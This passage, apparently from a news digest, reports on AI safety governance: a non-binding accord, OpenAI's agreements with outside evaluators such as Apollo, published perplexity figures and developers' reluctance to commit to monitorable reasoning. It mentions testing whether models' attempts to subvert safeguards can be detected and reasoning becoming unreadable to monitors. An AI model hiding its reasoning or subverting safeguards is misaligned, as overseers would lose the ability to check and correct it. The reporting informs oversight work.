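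Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could eventually include one for monitorability. The accord imposes no legal duties. AI Central points out that it has no deadlines or penalties and that the companies already had most of its controls. Signing it therefore required little change from them, and they have no need to evade it.

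On 16 November, OpenAI signed its agreement with Goodfire and similar ones with three other outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Apollo's work deals partly with readable reasoning. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that prevent OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

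*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, and has suggested that others use it to track progress. OpenAI's study links lower perplexity to better reasoning without written text, so these figures might give outsiders some warning that readable reasoning is becoming less necessary. The post also reports that Amodei has published a five-part outline for AI legislation, which is not binding.

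By early December, no leading developer had publicly promised to keep an architecture that depends on readable reasoning, or to withhold every model that fails a monitorability test. Many of the people who could make such a promise agree that pressure not to slow down alone is stopping them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports on a statement in which Amodei, Olah, Pachocki, Dragan and others say that every company and country faces this pressure, and that the tools to coordinate them don't exist yet.
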